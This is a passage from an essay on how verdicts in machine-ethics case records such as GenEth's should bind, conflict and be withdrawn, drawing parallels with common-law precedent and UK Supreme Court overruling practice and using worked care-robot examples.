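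All three forms have counterparts in an ethical case record. Nurses and drivers adapt to the machine's answers, which makes the answers harder to change. Each new verdict settles a few more comparisons, until adding a duty reopens many at once. INTHELEX's procedure produced two exception-free principles and many flawed ones from the same six driving cases.

Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer (2007), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, ask whether distinguishing improves the law over time. In their model, the best rule for a type of dispute depends on two facts. The first judge makes a rule that uses only one of them, with a cut-off that reflects his own bias. Later judges must respect that rule, but they can distinguish a new case by making the second fact count too. Distinguishing takes effort, so a judge does it only if she dislikes the existing rule enough.

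They find that distinguishing improves the law on average, even though the judges are biased, because the extra fact makes the rule more precise and opposing biases tend to cancel out. They call this the Cardozo theorem, after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo. Differences among judges both distort the law and cause it to develop, because a judge who agreed with the existing rule would have no reason to refine it. But in their analysis the law becomes fully efficient only under very special conditions.

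A much simpler calculation than theirs shows how the law can improve while still bound by its first decision. Suppose a dog owner should pay for a bite if the dog's aggressiveness and the owner's carelessness add up to at least 1, and that each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first judge looks only at aggressiveness and makes owners pay if it is above some cut-off. A second judge keeps that cut-off but adds two limits on carelessness, one for dogs above the cut-off and one for dogs below it. A fair judge chooses the limits that minimize errors. A biased judge cares three times as much about one kind of error, such as letting a liable owner off, as about the other.

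| First judge's cut-off | Errors under the first rule | After a fair second judge | After a biased second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the best available) | 25% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 0.8 (favours owners) | 34% | 17% | 21% |

Even the biased second judge improves the law. But a fair second judge still leaves 17% of cases wrong after a bad first cut-off, compared with 12.5% after a good first cut-off. That difference is permanent if nobody can move the cut-off or find another relevant fact.

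Adding a duty to a machine's principle is like distinguishing a case in law. The theorem suggests that adding duties will help on average, provided that people with different biases propose them. If the same three ethicists supply every verdict and every duty, nothing cancels their shared biases. The theorem also assumes that somebody who dislikes a rule can do something about it. A party who loses in court can appeal, but a patient who dislikes what a care robot does usually has no way to put a case before the ethicists.

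### When a system's own answers become verdicts

So far the record has contained only what experts decided. Lock-in becomes much worse if a system's own answers enter the record as verdicts.

In the hospital where case C arrived last, the robot tells relatives the truth about visitors because of that order, although no ethicist chose honesty over privacy. Suppose that after a year the maintainer wants a larger record and adds the robot's logged decisions, reasoning that nobody complained about them. The log contains (1, −1, 0), so the record now has a positive case in which honesty beats privacy.

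Once the answer is stored, relearning can't undo the accident. Before that, a shuffle test would have revealed the tie between honesty and privacy. Now the search rejects the principle favouring privacy because it fails the record test. The stored answer also settles 16 more comparisons, bringing the total from 54 to 70. If the maintainer runs the shuffle test again, every principle that fits the record favours honesty, so the result looks like a stable finding.

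It takes very few stored answers to fix everything the learner guessed. The C-last principle had 84 clear preferences, of which 30 were guesses. Suppose the log includes these two:

- (1, −1, −1), in which the robot was slightly more honest at a slight cost to both privacy and harm prevention
- (0, 2, −1), in which it protected privacy much better at a slight cost to harm prevention

These two cases are the weakest in which the principle's guesses still gave a clear preference. Each of the 30 guesses is at least as strong as one of them, or is the mirror image of a case that is. Once both cases are in the record, every principle that fits the record must give the same 84 preferences.

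Suppose the hospital where B came last does the same. Its robot evades the relative's question, so its log contains the opposite answer, (−1, 1, 0). If the hospitals later combine their records, the two answers will contradict each other, even though the ethicists at both hospitals gave identical verdicts. GenEth would report the contradiction, and a user who doesn't know where the entries came from may well add a new duty to account for it, when only the order of the cases caused it.

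Storing a principle's own answers in the record also weakens the record as a test of that principle. The principle automatically agrees with its own clear answers, so passing a hundred such cases gives no information about whether it is right.

Machine answers can also enter the record less openly, as when ILED counts unlisted instances as negative. An ethicist who approves a long list of logged decisions at once may examine only a few, but the record will show that she approved them all. A language model that labels new dilemmas after reading the existing principle may just repeat that principle in its labels.

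The maintainer can fix this by storing the source of every entry and running the record test only on verdicts that experts gave. If a logged decision seems important enough to become a verdict, the maintainer should put the dilemma to the ethicists without telling them what the robot did. If log entries are already in the record, the maintainer can remove them without overruling anyone.

### Reasons to accept being bound

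Real verdicts also bind people who had no part in them and may disagree. The best defence of this starts from what would happen if verdicts didn't bind these people.

Suppose two-thirds of a large group of ethicists would choose honesty in the relative's case and one-third would choose privacy. If a randomly chosen ethicist decides each request afresh, two patients in identical situations will get different treatment 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 44% of the time. If the first decision is binding, they will always get the same treatment, and patients and staff can predict it. Binding doesn't make the answers worse on average, because the expected share matching the majority's view is two-thirds either way. But it creates a one-third chance that every patient gets the minority's answer, rather than about a third of them.

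This comparison assumes that later ethicists know no more than the first one did. If they learn from experience, as Horne and Livengood argue people sometimes do, binding them to earlier verdicts keeps them from using what they have learned. Predictability and equal treatment still have some value in that case, but the project gets worse answers in exchange.

When people share authority, they have a reason to follow even a verdict they think is mistaken. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* justifies precedent partly as a form of social coordination, in which courts build one ordering of reasons together. Jack may think behaviour at school matters more than behaviour at home, when Jo has already ranked them the other way. If he ignores her ranking whenever he disagrees, she has no reason to respect his, and the children will learn to ask whichever parent is more likely to say yes. Following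 her ranking on this question gives him a say on the questions he decides first.

That exchange is fair only if both parents get to decide some of the important questions first. If Jo handles most of the early requests, the household ends up with her priorities. The same can happen when one ethicist judges most of a project's early cases. It helps to rotate the work among ethicists and to use a larger panel for verdicts that settle many comparisons. In the relative's case, a random panel of five that decides by majority would choose the answer most ethicists favor 79% of the time, compared with 67% for one ethicist. A panel is worth the extra effort for a verdict like (1, −1, −1), which settles 64 comparisons, but not for (2, 2, 2), which settles two.

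Systems like GenEth partly avoid the problem by admitting only cases on which the experts agree. A dilemma that splits the ethicists two to one should never enter the record, so nobody is bound by the minority's answer to it. The defence from shared authority matters more for Canavotto and Horty's approach, in which individuals make decisions that bind the others.

Jack owes Jo's decision some respect because she considered Emma's case and made up her mind. Answers copied from a robot's log are predictable and treat like cases alike, but Jack has no such reason to respect them, because nobody at either hospital ever weighed honesty against privacy.

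## Withdrawing or narrowing a past verdict

Ethicists can judge a case carefully and still contradict that verdict later. When they do, no principle can be consistent with every verdict until someone withdraws or narrows one of them.

Such a conflict could arise in the invented record about honesty, privacy and harm prevention. Suppose verdict A, (1, 1, −1), came from a case in which a patient asks a care robot about a test result. The robot can answer frankly when the two are alone, or vaguely while a nurse is in the room. The vague answer would upset the patient slightly less, but the panel preferred the frank, private one.

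A year later, the panel considers a confused man who wants to go out and meet his wife, who died long ago. The robot can tell him the truth, or it can say that she is coming later and warn the receptionist about him. The second option makes him slightly less likely to wander off and fall, and the panel prefers it. It is considerably less honest, slightly worse for his privacy and slightly better at preventing harm, so the new positive case, D, is (−2, −1, 1).

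The negative case of D is (2, 1, −1), which is at least as high as A on every duty, so no principle made of lower bounds fits the verdicts on both A and D. B (0, −1, 2) and C (−1, 0, 2) are compatible with D, so the panel has to resolve only the conflict between A and D.

### Four responses

The panel can respond in four ways, and each one locates the mistake somewhere else.

| Response | Where the mistake was | Comparisons then settled |
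|---|---|---|
| reject D | the new verdict | 54 of 125 (43%) |
| withdraw A and enter D | the old verdict | 80 of 125 (64%) |
| rescore D as (−2, −1, 2) | the description of a case | 64 of 125 (51%) |
| add a duty on which D scores 2 and the other cases 0 | the list of duties | 204 of 625 (33%) |

Rejecting D makes sense if the panel would take it back after seeing what it implies. In D, the panel accepted two losses for one slight gain, so D alone settles 80 comparisons, more than A, B and C combined. Under D, the robot should lie to any patient, confused or not, whenever a lie prevents a little harm. The panel may have been thinking only of one unhappy man. Its verdict may also have depended on the dilemma it judged just before.

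Withdrawing A makes sense if the ethicists no longer believe it, perhaps because they have since seen how patients react to frank answers. But entering D in its place also reverses A. The negative case of A, (−1, −1, 1), is at least as high as D, so every principle that fits D ranks the vague answer above the frank one when the nurse is present. Of the 24 comparisons that A alone had settled, eight keep their answer, 12 become open and four reverse. A panel that doubts both A and D can leave both out of the record, and B and C together then settle 30 comparisons.

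Rescoring makes sense if somebody described a case badly. For example, the confused man may live beside a busy road, so that keeping him indoors prevents considerable harm. However, adding one point to the differential for either privacy or harm prevention, in either case, would remove the conflict. A panel that wants to keep both verdicts therefore has four changes to choose from and will easily find an excuse for one. It is better for someone who hasn't heard about the conflict to rescore both cases.

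Distinguishing two cases makes sense if both verdicts are right and the record omits the difference between them. The confused man will forget what the robot tells him and grieve again tomorrow, so the panel might add a duty to spare people pointless grief. If the difference is one of degree, a finer scale can record it. For example, both cases may involve "slight" harm, but the panel may think the risk of a fall is worse than being upset.

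Adding a new duty can always remove a conflict. If D scores above zero on the new duty and every other case scores zero, then the sum of D and any other verdict is positive on that duty. The coverage constraint alone therefore never forces anyone to admit a mistake.

### How GenEth's user resolved three conflicts

In Anderson and Anderson's medication-reminder example, a system must decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient doesn't take a drug. Three conflicts arose, and the user resolved each one by finding a difference between the cases.

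In the first conflict, the drug would bring a small benefit, the patient didn't want it, and the user judged that the system should not notify. The user had entered only benefit as a feature for this case, and not notifying scored worse on it. A wider range of scores could not have resolved this, so GenEth prompted for another feature, and the user added respect for autonomy. The user resolved the second conflict, between a small and a considerable benefit, by widening the scale.

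The third conflict involved a patient who would get a small benefit but refused to respond to the reminder at all. This time the user wanted the system to notify, although the scores were the same as in the first conflict. The user decided that the patient's silence mattered in itself and added a duty to maximize interaction.

Rescoring would also have resolved the third conflict. The user gave a patient who says nothing the same autonomy score as one who says no, although silence doesn't clearly express a wish. If notifying doesn't affect the silent patient's autonomy, the differentials for harm, benefit and autonomy are (0, 2, 0). These are compatible with the earlier positive case, (0, −2, 2), so the principle needs no fourth duty. Adding the fourth duty, interaction, also added a clause, interaction ≥ 1, under which notifying is preferable whenever it does better on interaction, however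 badly it does on the other duties.

GenEth's prompt gives the user the option of changing a verdict, which here means rejecting D or reversing A, or of distinguishing the two cases by adding a feature or widening a range. The prompt doesn't list correcting a score within the existing range or leaving a dilemma undecided, although the user can edit or delete any case. Neither of GenEth's two checks would detect the conflict between A and D, so the maintainer has to find it by adding the two cases together.

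### Keeping a mistake alive by narrowing it

From the late 19th century until 1966, the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, could distinguish its own past decisions but not depart from them. In *Departing from Precedent* (2023), Lord Reed, the president of the UK Supreme Court, describes the "judicial gymnastics" the Lords' judges used to distinguish decisions they didn't want to follow. He notes that distinguishing on inadequate grounds itself damaged certainty and consistency.

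The same can happen in a case record. A settles 32 of the 125 comparisons, or 26%. Each added duty that doesn't apply to A reduces that share by two-fifths, so three such duties reduce it to less than 6%.

A still settles the same 32 comparisons in every situation that doesn't involve the new duties. If A was wrong about the test result, the robot will keep giving that patient the wrong kind of answer. The exceptions make A look almost harmless and the mistake harder to notice, because they remove the cases in which A's consequences looked worst.

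Narrowing is the right response when the difference between the cases is real, and the ethicists can test this by changing one feature at a time. Suppose the proposed difference between A and D is that the man in D can't retain the truth. The ethicists could then judge a version of D in which he is clear-headed and a version of A in which the patient with the test result is confused. If they would still lie to the clear-headed man, confusion doesn't explain their verdict, and the conflict with A remains. They should also score every earlier case on the new duty, because a duty that applies only to D is probably just another description of that case.

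A panel can also narrow a verdict by withdrawing the reason for it. In *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court*, Lord Burrows (2024), a justice of that court, separates a court's decision, the rule that explains the result, from the further reasoning behind that rule. His example is *Anns v Merton*, where the House of Lords held that council building inspectors owed a duty of care to the tenants of a defective block of flats. Judges later rejected the general test for negligence used in *Anns*, but the inspectors' duty remained law until another case overruled it, about 13 years after *Anns*. Similarly, ethicists who recorded a bad reason for a good verdict can delete the reason, and rewrite any clause based on it, without changing the verdict.

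### Finding the least costly withdrawal

Several verdicts in a large record may conflict at once. When a principle consists of lower bounds, every conflict is either between two verdicts or within a single verdict, which the maintainer must then withdraw. For the rest, the maintainer can list the conflicting pairs and look for sets of verdicts to withdraw that include at least one from each pair. The useful sets are those where reinstating any verdict would bring back a conflict. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general, but a person can do it by hand when there are only a few conflicts.

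In the record of A, B, C and D, the only such sets are A alone and D alone. Suppose the record also contains E, (2, 0, −1), in which a considerable gain in honesty justifies preventing slightly less harm. E conflicts with D too, so the panel has to withdraw either D or both A and E.

The panel should choose which verdicts to withdraw by considering how likely each is to be right and how much depends on it, rather than by counting them. Withdrawing D means losing only one verdict, but A and E may not be independent, since the same ethicist may have judged both on the same afternoon and chosen the second verdict to match the first.

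The experts' agreement gives some idea of the first. Anderson and Anderson suggest that a future version of GenEth could attach a degree of certainty to each clause, based perhaps on the size of the majority behind its training cases. Suppose that each ethicist is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and that each answer was equally likely beforehand. Three ethicists unanimously supported A, and five unanimously support D. Each ethicist's support multiplies the odds that a verdict is right by 7/3, which gives about 13 to 1 for A and 69 to 1 for D. Since A and D can't both be right, the probability is about 83% that D is right, 15% that A is right, and 1% that both are wrong. This calculation overstates the certainty if the ethicists weren't independent.

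Withdrawing a verdict unsettles only the comparisons that the remaining verdicts don't settle. In the original record, 24 comparisons depend on A alone, six on B alone, and six on C alone. B and C overlap, so if the panel withdraws one, most of that verdict's answers still follow from the other.

These counts have to cover all the verdicts the panel would withdraw, taken together. Once E is in the record, half of the 24 comparisons that depended on A also follow from E. Withdrawing only A would then unsettle 12 comparisons and withdrawing only E would unsettle six, but withdrawing both would unsettle 30, because another 12 follow from either verdict. The maintainer should also give more weight to situations that come up often. A high count shows that a withdrawal would be disruptive, but it is not evidence that the verdict is right.

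### Favouring the oldest, newest or best-supported verdict

Some projects may prefer a fixed policy to weighing each conflict separately. If the oldest verdict always prevails, early verdicts are permanent. Under this policy, the panel keeps A and rejects D, and the record settles 54 comparisons. If D had arrived before A, the panel would have rejected A instead, and the record would settle 80. The two records give opposite answers on four comparisons, including A itself, although the ethicists' opinions are the same.

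If the newest verdict always prevails, no early verdict is permanent, but the result still depends on the order of the cases, because the last panel decides instead of the first. One careless verdict can also displace several good ones, as D would displace both A and E. And the answers may keep changing. If two-thirds of ethicists hold one view on a dilemma and a new panel of five reconsiders it every year by majority vote, two successive panels will disagree 33% of the time. Reed cites a judge's similar warning that if a second court could replace one tenable view with another, a third court could bring back the first, and no decision would ever be final.

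Favouring the best-supported verdict removes the effect of the order in which cases were judged, provided that support doesn't depend on that order. An early verdict then lasts only until a better-supported one contradicts it. However, early verdicts have had more time to gain support, and ethicists who know the recorded answer may go along with it. To measure support fairly, the maintainer needs new judgments from people who don't know which verdict is in the record.

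A sensible compromise is to keep the old verdict unless a new panel unanimously rejects it. With the same two-to-one division of opinion, a panel of five would have a 0.4% chance of overturning a verdict that most ethicists support and a 13% chance of overturning one that most oppose. Correction would be slow, but after five reviews by different panels the chance of it is about even. Burrows similarly says that the Supreme Court should tend not to overrule an earlier decision unless the justices hearing the case are unanimous.

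### The Practice Statement of 1966

In 1898, the House of Lords held that it could not overrule itself, because people's dealings would become uncertain if every question could be reargued. Only Parliament could correct its mistakes. In 1966, its judges issued a Practice Statement saying they would treat their earlier decisions as normally binding but depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They promised to remember the danger of upsetting existing contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law.

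Rose (2022), another Supreme Court justice, observes that the courts have applied this broad power narrowly. Burrows counts 14 cases in which the House of Lords explicitly used it to overrule a decision before the Supreme Court took over in 2009, or about one every three years. The legal scholar Alan Paterson puts the number at almost 25. By March 2024, the Supreme Court had explicitly used the power only three times. Both courts also overruled several decisions without mentioning the Practice Statement, so specialists disagree on the total.

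The House of Lords appears to have first explicitly used its power to overrule its own decisions in 1972, in the case of a six-year-old boy who got through a broken fence and was injured on a live railway line. It had held in 1929 that occupiers owed trespassers no duty of care. It overruled that decision and held that the railway owed the boy a limited duty.

Another reversal is closer to the care robot's problem. In 1985, the House of Lords let doctors largely decide how much to tell patients about the risks of treatment. The Supreme Court departed from this in 2015, in the case of a woman whose doctor hadn't warned her about the risks of a normal delivery. Reed explains that patients had come to expect more information and more say in their treatment. An ethics panel could have faithfully recorded professional opinion in 1985 and still needed to change its verdict later.

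As a safeguard, the court convenes at least seven justices, rather than the usual five, if a party gives notice that it will ask the court to overrule one of its decisions. The justices don't overrule a decision just because they would decide it differently. Burrows considers how clearly wrong the decision was, with hindsight, and how much disruption overruling it would cause. Reed says recent decisions tend to be easier to reconsider because fewer people have relied on them. Burrows doubts that age matters in itself, since a new decision can already be important and an old one may affect hardly anyone.

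An ethics panel can be somewhat less cautious than a court about withdrawing a verdict, because a revised principle changes only what the machine does from then on. When a court overrules a decision, the new rule also applies to past events, so it may upset arrangements people made years ago.

### Can a revisable verdict bind anyone?

If a panel can withdraw a verdict whenever it likes, the verdict doesn't seem to bind it. The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin raise this objection to weak accounts of precedent. In *Los jueces como creadores de reglas* ("Judges as Rule Makers"), they consider courts that face their own earlier decisions, as a panel does when it returns to its own verdicts, or those of courts of equal rank. On their view, a precedent binds only if it works as a serious rule, controlling every later case it applies to unless a court with the authority to overrule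 it does so. A judge who follows a precedent only when she thinks doing so is best on balance decides as she would if precedents had no authority.

In *Precedent and Discretion* (2020), William Baude makes a related criticism of proposals by US Supreme Court justices. He argues that if judges may choose whether to follow precedent, it expands their discretion instead of limiting it. A panel with the same freedom could defend A by appealing to consistency when it likes the result, and withdraw A as a mistake when it doesn't.

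Horty replies that letting judges modify earlier rules doesn't mean letting them modify the rules however they like. He starts from two limits that the philosopher Joseph Raz set out: a later court may only narrow a rule, by adding a condition, and the narrowed rule must still give the original result in the earlier cases that relied on it. Suppose Jo lets nine-year-old Emma stay up to watch television because children of nine or over may do so. Jack can refuse twelve-year-old Max by adding "unless they haven't done their homework", since Emma had done hers. He can't refuse by adding "if they have finished their dinner", because Emma hadn't finished hers either. Horty shows that following Raz's limits is equivalent to respecting the ranking of reasons that earlier courts established, which explains why these limits are the right ones.

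This is a good answer as long as the list of relevant features is fixed. Jack needs a real difference between the children, and sometimes there won't be one. But GenEth's user can add a duty at any time, and a new duty can remove any conflict while preserving every earlier verdict. Raz's limits then rule out almost nothing, and Alexander and Sherwin's objection applies again. For verdicts to bind, the project must make it difficult to add a duty as well as to withdraw a verdict.

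Overruling needs limits too. Alexander and Sherwin allow it if the court has the authority. Similarly, a verdict can bind an ordinary panel even if a larger panel can withdraw it, because the ordinary panel must follow the verdict even when it disagrees. The verdict also binds the larger panel if that panel can withdraw it only for a clear mistake, not just because it prefers another answer.

### A review procedure

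The project should agree on a procedure before the first conflict, because afterwards everybody will know which verdict each rule would save. Any of the following should trigger a review:

- A new verdict and an old one add up to zero or less on every duty.
- A retest shows that the ethicists' verdict changes with the order of the dilemmas.
- The machine causes harm, or somebody affected by it complains, and the action followed from a recorded verdict.
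- The panel wants to distinguish the same verdict for a third time.

A panel larger than the original, including some members who took no part in the first verdict, should decide whether to withdraw or narrow it. They should judge both dilemmas separately and in writing, in varying orders, before learning which verdict is older. They should wait until then to discuss whether one verdict is clearly wrong, somebody misdescribed a case, or the cases really differ. A separate person should report how often the affected situations arise and who relies on the current answers. The same panel should also have to approve any duty added to resolve the conflict.

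During the review, the machine can keep using the old principle, with the new dilemma listed as undecided. If the new verdict suggests that the machine is doing serious harm, the machine should refer such situations to a person until the panel has decided.

After any change to the record, the maintainer should:

1. Add every pair of remaining cases again to check for conflicts, including pairs that a new scale or duty has affected.
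2. Check whether earlier panels added any duties only to distinguish the verdict that has now gone. The principle may no longer need them.
3. Relearn the principle from scratch.
4. Run the record test and the shuffle test, then measure the flip rate against the principle in use.
5. Send the experts examples of the answers that changed, starting with reversals.

The log should list the date, the trigger, the votes, the reasons, any old and new scores, and the comparisons that the change reopened or reversed. It should also record explicitly whether the panel withdrew, reversed or narrowed the verdict. Burrows wants judges to be equally explicit, because when a court overrules a decision silently, readers may later think it also overruled others that it meant to keep.

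The maintainer should mark a withdrawn verdict as inactive instead of deleting it. If D replaces A, verdicts B and C should also stay on record, even though both follow from D, because a later panel may withdraw D.
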